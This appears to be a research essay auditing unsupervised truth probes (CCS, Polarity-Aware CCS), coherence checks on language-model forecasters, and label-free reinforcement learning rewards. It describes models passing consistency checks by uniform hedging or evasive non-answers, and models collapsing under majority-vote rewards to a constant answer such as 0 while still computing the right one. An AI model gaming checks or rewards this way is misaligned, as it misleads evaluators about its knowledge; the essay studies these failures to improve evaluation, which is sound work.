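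The centring argument is also incomplete. It applies equally to "yes" and "no", so training only on correct mathematical solutions should do as much harm as training only on incorrect ones. But Canavan and colleagues found that only the all-correct training set made CCS and PCA worse. The model may represent some wrong solutions as more clearly wrong than others, and these differences may remain after the average is subtracted. That would explain how a probe can learn anything from one class, but not why it learns better from incorrect solutions.

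The original results suggest how much knowing the label balance improves accuracy. Burns and colleagues' zero-shot baseline averaged 62.8 percent before calibration and 67.2 percent after it. Calibration imposes an even split, which is right only because the researchers had balanced the labels. The gain of 4.4 points is slightly larger than CCS's advantage over the calibrated baseline. Comparing CCS with that baseline is reasonably fair, since both benefit from the balance, but neither accuracy can be expected to carry over to unbalanced data. As an example of such data, Angsten and Hays give the question of whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic for humanity, to which one hopes the answer is almost always "no".

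An auditor can retrain the method on class splits of 80/20, 90/10 and 99/1, with each class as the majority in turn, and report accuracy and AUROC for each split. If performance holds up, the method did not depend on balanced classes.

Researchers can sometimes balance the data without labels. If each question asks which of two candidate answers is right, putting the candidates in random order makes "choice 1" correct about half the time. Yes-no questions are harder to balance. Researchers could ask whether a plan is safe in half the prompts and whether it is dangerous in the other half. "Yes" would then be correct about half the time, but this would create a new trivial solution, which is to call every plan safe. Its answers are opposite within each contrast pair and evenly divided between "yes" and "no". If one plan in a hundred is dangerous, this solution is also 99 percent accurate, though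 it never detects a dangerous plan.

### 3. Prompts, layers and other settings

Researchers who try several prompts and keep the most accurate one are using labels to choose the method's answers. This can also happen without an explicit search, as in the TruthfulQA experiment of Farquhar and colleagues. The instructions that improved accuracy on Chinchilla asked for literal and carefully researched answers. They came word for word from the creators of TruthfulQA, who had already found that these instructions improved the answers that models wrote. Farquhar and colleagues did not tune the prompt themselves, but anyone who adopts it on the creators' recommendation benefits from somebody else's labels.

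The size of the effect depends on the model. On Chinchilla, the improvement was largest for PCA and k-means. On T5, most accuracies were close to chance with all three prompts, so choosing among them would have helped little.

Burns and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by averaging over 8 to 13 prompts per dataset. The exception is an experiment on how much data CCS needs, in which they trained on the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy for each model and dataset, then tested on all the prompts. CCS sometimes did well after training on a single contrast pair. But choosing the most accurate prompt requires labels, and a user without them might need more data or get worse answers.

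By a rough calculation, reporting only the best of nine prompts would add about nine points to calibrated zero-shot's accuracy and about five to CCS's. This assumes that accuracies are roughly normally distributed, so that the best of nine prompts is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and uses the standard deviations given earlier (6.1 points for calibrated zero-shot and 3.2 for CCS). Even five points is more than CCS's average advantage, so comparing one method's best prompt with the other's average could easily reverse the ranking.

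The choice of layer can also depend on labels. Burns and colleagues chose between a model's encoder and decoder by the unsupervised loss, and chose their learning rate because it consistently gave a low loss, so neither choice needed labels. But they also found that middle layers gave better accuracy than the last layer on T5 and UnifiedQA. A later researcher who uses middle layers for that reason relies on the labels used to measure that accuracy.

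Canavan and colleagues use the layer where CCS performs best on their unmodified mathematics dataset. This choice uses labels and favours CCS. They conclude that CCS and the other methods are unreliable, so the bias strengthens their case. It would be a more serious problem in a paper reporting that CCS worked.

The choice of datasets and models can also bring in label information. Farquhar and colleagues left out some of the original datasets, partly because CCS had been inaccurate on them. Burns and colleagues had fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa on labelled examples of whether one sentence implies another, because the zero-shot baseline needed it. To check whether CCS depended on this, they tested it on Amazon reviews using DeBERTa without the fine-tuning. Accuracy was 93.7 percent, about the same as with the fine-tuning, so the extra labels made little difference on that dataset.

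Applying the same search to random guesses gives an estimate of how much a search over settings could inflate a result. With 400 questions, the best of 100 sets of coin tosses scores about 57 percent if each set's answers can also be inverted. Real probes can gain more, because their accuracies vary more than those of coin tosses. A cleaner test is to choose every setting on one group of datasets and report results on others without changing anything. The method would still have used labels, but only from other tasks, and a user could do the same. If no labelled tasks are available, the average and worst results over a set of reasonable prompts are more informative than the best.

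### 4. Selection of runs

Burns and colleagues keep the run with the lowest loss, which they can identify without labels. Keeping the most accurate run would require them.

The effect of choosing a run by its accuracy on labeled data could depend on the dataset. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* reports 100 percent accuracy on simple comparisons, with no visible variation between starting points, so selecting a run would change nothing. On SNLI, mean accuracy at the answer token was 71 percent, with a standard deviation of 14 points. The most accurate of ten such probes would probably score close to 90 percent, a gain of almost 20 points without any improvement to the method.

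Choosing the run with the lowest loss is legitimate, but it can hide this variation. In the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment, only some of the CCS probes tracked the added word, so a single selected run would have shown only one of the two outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues report all 50 runs because they are interested in how robust the method is.

A plot of each run's loss against its accuracy shows whether the loss is a good basis for selection. If the runs with lower losses are also more accurate, a user can select by loss with some confidence. If there is no relation, the selected run is no better than a random one. The plot needs labels, but only to evaluate the selection rule.

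Label information can also enter through the choice of sign when results are averaged over several runs. Suppose half the runs are 80 percent accurate and the other half give exactly the opposite answers. Using labels to choose each run's sign gives an average accuracy of 80 percent, while leaving the signs alone gives 50 percent. A user can align the runs without labels by reversing any that disagree with the first run on most questions, which leaves only one sign to choose for the whole group.

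### An audit of Polarity-Aware CCS

Sadiekh and colleagues propose Polarity-Aware CCS to analyse how models represent harmful and safe statements "without any supervision". They write pairs of opposing statements, such as "Men should not show vulnerability" and "Men can show vulnerability and be respected". They make one copy of each statement ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No", which gives four texts per pair, and train an ordinary CCS probe on the activations.

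Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ now be the probe's outputs for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and let $h^+$ and $h^-$ be those for the harmful one. The first of their two new measures, *polar consistency*, has the size

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s^+ - h^-)^2 + (s^- - h^+)^2\right].$$

The first measure is negative if the probe favours one statement when the ending is "Yes" and the other when the ending is "No". Values near zero are best. The second measure is the *contradiction index*, $s^+h^+ + s^-h^-$, which is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The table shows the results of the audit.

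| Place to look | What Sadiekh and colleagues did | Where labels enter |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Distinguished "safe-aligned" from "harm-aligned" probes | The distinction needs a sign; the two measures do not |
| Class balance | Wrote one safe and one harmful statement per pair | People's judgements of harm determine the pairs and balance the data |
| Models and layers | Required an accuracy of at least 0.625 from each model | In the filter, though it removed none of the large models |
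| Reference values | Took medians over layers with an accuracy of at least 0.75 | In the choice of layers |
| Runs | Averaged ten | Not in the averaging itself |

Exchanging $s^+$ with $s^-$ and $h^+$ with $h^-$ leaves both measures unchanged, so calculating them doesn't require labels. But the same exchange reverses the probe's sign, turning a safe-aligned probe into a harm-aligned one. The CCS loss is the same for both, so random starting weights can determine which one training produces. A harm-aligned result is therefore no evidence that the model believes the harmful statements.

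Both measures also stay the same when the safe and harmful statements are swapped, so they depend on which statements are opposites but not on which one is harmful. When one statement directly negates the other, the pairing follows from logic. Other pairs consist of independently worded statements, and there a person has to judge that one is harmful and the other is a safe alternative. Those pairs depend on labels, because without such judgements they would not exist to be tested.

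The reference values depend on labels more directly. They are a median polar consistency of 0.055 and a median contradiction index of 0.410, calculated from the large models' layers that separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75 percent accuracy. Only 28 percent of the large models' layers were that accurate on the two main datasets. Selecting these layers required labels, so judging a new model by the medians relies on those labels too.

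The method needs the separation accuracy for more than measuring success, because the other two measures don't rule out probes that ignore truth. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a polar consistency of zero, the ideal value, and a contradiction index of 0.5, not far from the reference value of 0.410. A probe that responds only to whether a statement contains "not", with outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, would have a polar consistency of zero and a contradiction index of 0.18 on any pair where just one statement contains the word.

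Comparing the probes' answers with the labels shows that neither probe detects harm. A probe that always answers 0.5 does not separate harmful statements from safe ones. In the dataset built from negations, 52.8 percent of the harmful statements and 47.5 percent of the safe ones contain "not", so a probe that detected only this word would separate them with an accuracy of just 53 percent. Sadiekh and colleagues recommend interpreting the two measures together with the separation accuracy, so a user needs labelled statements to tell a consistent representation of harm from a hedge.

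## Scoring and training models on the coherence of their answers

Besides probing a language model, researchers can check the coherence of what it writes, which is what most people rely on. They ask it several related questions and compare the answers. A model can hedge in the ways already described when it answers with probabilities, and when it answers in ordinary text it can also avoid contradicting itself by never committing to anything.

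### Consistency checks on forecasts

Paleka and colleagues built their ten checks for forecasts whose outcomes nobody knows yet. To test whether consistency predicts accuracy, they also needed questions with known outcomes. They used 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and another 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All of them concerned events after the models' training data ended.

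The forecasters were eight language models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. Some ran both with and without an instruction to reason first, which made 15 set-ups. Nearly all set-ups answered 500 sets of related questions for each check.

The size of a violation is the guaranteed profit mentioned earlier, which a trader makes in a simulated market. A trader who moves the price of a statement from $p$ to $p'$ earns $\log p' - \log p$ if the statement is true and $\log(1-p') - \log(1-p)$ if it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.7 to a statement and 0.4 to a paraphrase of it. A trader who moves both prices to 0.555 earns 0.095 whether the statement is true or false, and no other price guarantees more.

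This measure treats a gap near 0 or 1 as worse than the same gap near 0.5. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 to a statement and its negation sum to 1.1, which is 0.1 too high, and the violation is 0.010. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.9, which is 0.1 too low, but the violation is 0.057. This is reasonable because a probability of 0.01 is a much stronger claim than 0.11. It also means that a forecaster with errors of a fixed size looks more consistent if its answers stay near 0.5.

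The table shows how strongly violations of each check correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Always 0.5 | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | passes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | passes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | passes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | passes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
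| And | passes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | passes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Expected evidence | passes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| But | fails | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Cond | fails | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | fails | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten together | fails | 0.62 | 0.49 |

On the news questions, the three checks that a constant 0.5 fails have the three highest correlations, and the other seven average 0.03. The questions from forecasting sites give less support to the idea that a check is informative only if a constant 0.5 fails it. There, the correlation is only 0.20 for But, which a constant 0.5 fails, and 0.68 for And, which it passes.

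The sample is also too small for fine comparisons. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, such as Llama 3.1 8B without reasoning, because including them would have unfairly favoured their hypothesis. That leaves at most 14 set-ups, several of which share a model. Even if all 14 set-ups were independent, the 95 percent interval around −0.36 would run from about −0.75 to 0.21, and the one around 0.71 from about 0.29 to 0.90.

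Better models may simply be better at both tasks. As a comparison, Paleka and colleagues correlated the Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and got 0.55 on the site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The aggregate consistency score did only slightly better, at 0.62 and 0.49. (Their second measure of violations, based on a statistical test, reached 0.85 and 0.66.)

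None of the forecasters was hedging deliberately. A forecaster that answered 50% to every question would have a Brier score of 0.25, as bad as any in the sample, but no coherence violations. Paleka and colleagues have also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, and nobody can use their outcomes to expose such a forecaster until the questions resolve.

### Repairing forecasts by arbitrage

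The trader's calculation also produces a coherent set of prices, and Paleka and colleagues built *ArbitrageForecaster* to test whether these prices make better forecasts. It takes a question, generates the related questions needed for a check, asks a base model all of them, and replaces the original forecast with the trader's price. The repaired forecasts for related questions can still be inconsistent with one another, so the procedure can run again on its own output.

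Using all ten checks would take 49 model calls per question, and four nested rounds would cost about $2,500 per question. Paleka and colleagues therefore tried only three checks, with GPT-4o-mini as the base model. The table shows results on news questions after four rounds.

| Repaired with | Violation on that check | Mean violation, all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
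| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each repair improved consistency on the check it targeted. Accuracy improved slightly in two cases and got worse in the two that involved negation, so Paleka and colleagues report no reliable gain. Always answering 0.5 would have a mean violation of about 0.04, lower than that of the forecaster repaired with negation, but a worse Brier score, 0.25 instead of 0.201.

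The negation repair increased violations on five of the ten checks, exactly the five that include a conjunction such as "P and Q" or "Q but not P". The violation on Cond, for instance, rose from 0.062 to 0.131. One possible explanation is that GPT-4o-mini underestimates the probability of negated conjunctions. If it gives 0.2 to "P and Q" but only 0.6 to "not both P and Q", the repair raises the conjunction from 0.2 to 0.29. The pair is then coherent, but the conjunction may now be too probable compared with P and Q. Making two answers coherent can therefore spread the error in the worse one to the better one.

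For training, Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing a few checks at random for each question, which takes less compute than using all ten and makes it harder for a model to specialise. About 71 percent of three-check draws include at least one check that the constant 0.5 fails, but the fair-coin hedger passes every draw. Their other proposal, the adversary mentioned earlier, can catch only a hedger that overlooks a logical relation between the questions.

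### Coherence without knowledge on stock returns

Coherence also correlates with accuracy in newer models. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each prompt listed a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Cutting the returns at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations gives four bins, and combining the bins gives 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. The models answered each question in a separate session.

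Andrews and Sarkar also measure incoherence by a guaranteed profit, but with fixed prices and a cap of $1 on the total stake. A profit of 0.02 means that making the answers coherent requires changing at least one of them by 0.02, but none by more than that. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models' rankings by profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91.

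Part of this correlation follows mathematically. Predd and colleagues proved that moving incoherent answers to the nearest coherent ones improves the Brier score whichever events occur. For Mistral Small 3.2, a profit of 0.199 implies an improvement of at least 0.0028 per event, a noticeable share of the full range of 0.019.

Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain of one specific outcome is perfectly coherent, even if it is very wrong. Their design makes it easy to calculate scores for this forecaster and two others that give the same answers for every stock. The Brier scores are based on the assumption that scaled returns follow a standard normal distribution, except for the uniform hedge's score, which doesn't depend on the outcome.

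| Answers for every stock | Guaranteed profit | Average p(1−p) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 for each bin | 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| Normal-distribution probabilities for each bin | 0 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| Certain of a return between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.376 |

All three tie for first on coherence, ahead of every model. The uniform hedge also has a better Brier score than the worst of the fifteen models, although it uses no return data. Daily stock returns are so hard to predict that a forecast can do little better than a sensible constant. Brier scores here should be compared with the hedge's score, because the usual benchmark of 0.25 is too lenient.

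Measured incoherence also depends on whether researchers ask the questions together or separately. When GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 events in one prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) cautions that a model shown all the candidate answers together can make their probabilities coherent by simple arithmetic. Asking the questions separately is a better test of whether the model's answers agree when nothing prompts it to reconcile them.

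Irrelevant remarks had large effects in separate sessions. Incoherence rose significantly when the prompt mentioned that the user had drunk coffee that morning, and it rose most when the prompt mentioned the user's optimism or gut feeling. A forecaster that ignores its input would be unaffected by these remarks, so uniform hedging also achieves stability under irrelevant changes without any forecasting skill.

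### Training forecasters

Several proposals would use such measurements to train models. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using their measure of guaranteed profit as a reward for whole sets of answers. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) develops the same penalty, along with penalties for choices between goods and between risky portfolios, and suggests using a second model to generate difficult problems. Andrews stresses that the penalties are for measurement and regularisation and are "not a standalone objective". A model with a penalty of zero behaves as though it had some set of beliefs, but those could be any beliefs.

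*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) trains models to be consistent over time. Its loss compares a model's short-horizon predictions with its long-horizon ones, and a theorem shows that a small loss makes the model's beliefs approximately a *martingale*, meaning that the average of its future predictions equals its present one. For example, a forecaster who expects to assign a claim a higher probability tomorrow should already do so today. But a model that always answers 0.5 also has martingale beliefs, so this constraint needs a safeguard against uniform hedging too.

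A less risky option is to add consistency to a reward based on outcomes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes an extra reward for consistent reasoning, because a forecaster can otherwise earn rewards without reasoning properly. For example, a random guess on a yes-no question is right half the time.

Training on outcomes alone can also improve consistency. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained Qwen3 models on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles. The model gives a short answer, such as a name, and a probability $q$ that the answer is right. Its reward is $1-(1-q)^2$ if the answer is right and $-q^2$ if it is wrong. The trained model became more accurate and better calibrated, and improved on the consistency checks of Paleka and colleagues, which were not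 part of its reward. Using ArbitrageForecaster to make forecasts more consistent, by contrast, did little to improve their accuracy. The two experiments used different models and methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Even a reward based on outcomes can give a model too little incentive to attempt hard questions. If the model states probability $q$ for an answer whose true probability of being right is $p$, its expected reward is $2pq - q^2$, which reaches its maximum of $p^2$ at $q = p$. Finding a better answer that raises $p$ from 0.05 to 0.10 therefore adds only 0.0075. Chandak and colleagues found that optimising this score alone hurt exploration on hard questions, while rewarding accuracy alone hurt calibration, and they combined the two. Simply adding the two rewards would increase the gain from the same improvement to 0.0575.

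### Confidence that is always high

A model can also pass coherence checks by being sure of everything. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compares ways of measuring a model's confidence in its own written answers, such as asking it for a probability or sampling 16 answers and counting how many agree. The table gives the results for a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters.

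| Measure | Stated probability | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|
| Average violation of the product rule | 0.060 | 0.257 |
| More confident in a harder question than in one it implies | 4.9% | 31.0% |
| Average gap between 1 and the sum over different answers | 5.055 | 0 |
| AUROC for right against wrong answers | 0.559 | 0.825 |

Under the product rule, confidence in a two-step question should equal confidence in the first step times confidence in the second step given the first. Nearly all the stated probabilities were extreme, mostly close to 1, and values close to 1 roughly satisfy the rule because 1 × 1 = 1. They also left little room for one question to get a higher probability than another. The stated probabilities therefore look far more coherent on the top two rows, although they barely separate right answers from wrong ones.

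The third row shows the problem, because different answers to the same question can't all be nearly certain. Agreement passes this check by construction, since the shares of the samples always sum to 1. Without this check, the less useful measure would have scored better on the battery.

### Text that commits to nothing

For ordinary text, a consistency check often tests whether two answers contradict each other. A model can avoid contradiction by replying "It depends" to both "Is this bridge safe?" and "Is this bridge unsafe?", or by refusing to answer. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training language models to be consistent across related prompts, but warn that training might produce "overly conservative behaviors that trivially avoid contradiction".

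Whether a check allows a model to never commit depends on the check's exact wording. Let $y$ be 1 if the model says "yes" to a question and 0 if it says anything else. A rule against saying "yes" to both bridge questions requires $y_1 + y_2 \leq 1$, whereas a rule that exactly one answer must be "yes" requires $y_1 + y_2 = 1$. A model that never commits has $y_1 = y_2 = 0$, which satisfies the inequality but not the equation. Similarly, a forecaster who answers 0 to everything fails only the negation check.

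Pres and colleagues give examples of both kinds of rule. One gives full marks to any two responses that are factually consistent, so a model can pass by answering "It depends" each time. Another rejects that answer because it requires the model to give contradictory verdicts on contradictory statements. This stricter rule has the usual drawback of also penalising a model that has no information about the bridge and says so.

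A model can also satisfy a rule of the form "if X, then Y" *vacuously*, by never predicting X. For a model that labels pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral, one reasonable rule is that if sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A. A model that labels every pair neutral can't break this rule, because it never reports a contradiction.

Counting violations only where the "if" part of the rule applies removes the advantage. Suppose a model reports a contradiction for 5 of 1,000 pairs and breaks the rule in 2 of those cases. Its violation rate is 0.2 percent over all pairs but 40 percent over the 5 where the rule applies. Evaluations should also report the number of such cases, because the rate is undefined when there are none.

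TruthfulQA, the set of misleading questions used in earlier experiments, dealt with the same issue in 2021. It counted "I have no comment" as truthful because the answer asserts nothing false. A model could get a perfect score for truthfulness by repeating that answer, so TruthfulQA scored informativeness separately.

For questions with known answers, the number the model attempts and the number it gets right serve the same purpose. Suppose one model attempts all of 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong, while another attempts 55 and gets 50 right and 5 wrong. If each right answer adds a point and each mistake subtracts one, the second model scores higher, 45 to 20, despite having fewer right answers. A model that refuses every question never contradicts itself but scores 0. Matta and colleagues exclude refusals from their analysis, so their results describe only the answers the model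 gave.

Pres and colleagues suggest combining consistency training with ordinary objectives that reward helpfulness and specific answers, or limiting how far the model can move from its original behaviour. Rewarding specific answers discourages evasion, but the reward must also depend on correctness, because otherwise a precise false answer would earn it too. Staying close to the original model preserves its knowledge, but also any evasiveness and mistakes.

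### Reinforcement learning without labels

In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earned higher rewards. For mathematics, the reward usually comes from checking the final answer. Researchers have also tried rewards that don't require knowing the correct answer. A common method is to sample several answers to a question, treat the most frequent as correct, and reward every answer that matches it. Other methods reward the model for being confident.

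These rewards exclude hedging, since a model that spreads its answers over many possibilities rarely gives the same answer twice. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that when a model is trained with the majority reward on a single question, the probability of its most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is true.

A made-up example shows why this can help at first. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60 percent of the time on each of six questions. On each of four others, it gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 50 percent of the time. Its average accuracy is 48 percent. If training makes the model always give its most likely answer, it gets the first six questions right and the other four wrong, and its accuracy rises to 60 percent. The gain comes from answering more consistently, and the model loses the right answers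 it occasionally gave on the other four questions.

Training a model on the coherence of its answers can produce large, real gains. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) trained a model on majority-vote answers to mathematics problems and tested it on three unseen sets of competition problems. At its peak, the model performed about twice as well as the original, but longer training could make performance collapse. A small labeled validation set was enough to identify a good stopping point, though the procedure then requires labels.

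The collapse can also extend across questions, so that the model gives the same answer to different problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 training steps on science problems. In one, about preparing a sugar solution, the model correctly works out that 68.4 grams of sucrose are needed. In the other, about the maximum speed of a wheel, it finds the right formula. Both times, it then gives 0 as its final answer. All the sampled answers agree on 0, so each gets the full reward.

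This is the counterpart of a CCS probe that outputs "yes" for every question. The model is consistent and fully decisive, but its final answer no longer depends on the question. Unlike the probe, the model still computes the correct answer before discarding it.

A calculation in *JURY-RL* (2026) explains why a wrong majority is hard to dislodge. It concerns *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common training algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for its group and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If a share $v$ of the answers belongs to the majority and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the adjusted rewards are

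$$\sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}} \text{ for the majority}, \qquad -\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}} \text{ for the others}.$$

| Share in the majority | Majority answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −1 |
| 90% | 0.33 | −3 |
| 99% | 0.10 | −9.95 |

As agreement grows, joining the majority earns less and less, but the penalty for disagreeing becomes very large. A rare correct answer therefore gets a severe penalty if the majority is wrong. Once every answer agrees, all the rewards are equal and the algorithm has nothing left to learn from. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Chandak and colleagues do with their outcome-based reward, would limit the penalty to 1 but still favour the majority.

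*Co-rewarding* (2025) compares how models collapse under different rewards, again when trained on mathematics. Rewarding certainty or low entropy concentrates the model's probability on a very small set of tokens. Under the majority reward, the model learns to put a wrong but consistent answer in the box for its final result, while its reasoning stays mostly intact. Its performance on programming and general knowledge tests was similar before and after the collapse, so someone who checked only those tests could miss it.

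Researchers do not agree on when these rewards are safe. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question as unsettled and examines whether the errors of a majority reward push the model in a shared direction across a batch of problems. If they push in different directions, they may largely cancel out. When a model answers 0 to everything, the errors do not cancel, because they all push it the same way. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also finds early success followed by collapse, but reports that small datasets prevent the collapse and that even incorrect majority votes can improve reasoning. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) models training on a fixed set of answers as a race between the leading ones, and finds that the race is decided early and that later training mostly reinforces the early leader.

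The mutual information score from clustering is a simple way to detect uniform answers without labels. It is zero for any constant answer, so it would drop towards zero as the answers to unrelated problems all became 0, even while the reward stayed at its maximum. The score is better for monitoring training than as a reward, because a model could keep it high by giving a different wrong answer to each question.

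### A protocol for reporting coherence

The following steps apply to forecasts and, with small changes, to text.

1. **Ask related questions in separate sessions.** List the base statements first and work out all the logical relations between them. Include at least one check that requires probabilities to sum to 1, since always answering 0 can pass without it.

2. **Score uninformative baselines on the same questions.** These should include always 0.5, always 0, always 1 and the fair-coin hedger, adjusted for any logical relations between the base statements. For text, include a model that always declines to answer and one that gives the same answer every time. If a baseline matches or beats the model, the coherence score is no evidence of knowledge.

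3. **Report decisiveness beside coherence.** For probabilities, the average of $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a constant 0.5 and 0 for complete certainty. For text, give the share of questions that the model attempts. Report how much its answers vary between questions as well, because a model that always says "yes" is fully decisive.

4. **Keep some questions with known answers out of training.** Report the Brier score on them, or the numbers of right, wrong and missing answers. A forecaster who gives its preferred answer 0.75 and is right that often has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. About 50 independent questions would put this two standard errors below the hedge's 0.25. For a forecaster who says 0.6 and is right 60 percent of the time, it would take almost 400.

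5. **Include some questions whose correct probability is 0.5.** Fair coins will do. They show whether training has taught the model to sound certain when it shouldn't.

6. **Compare decisiveness on known and unknown questions.** A model may answer familiar questions well and hedge on the rest. If the average of $p(1-p)$ is 0.10 on the questions with known answers and 0.24 on the others, the good Brier score applies only to the first set. The hedging on the others may be justified, but a coherence score can't settle that.
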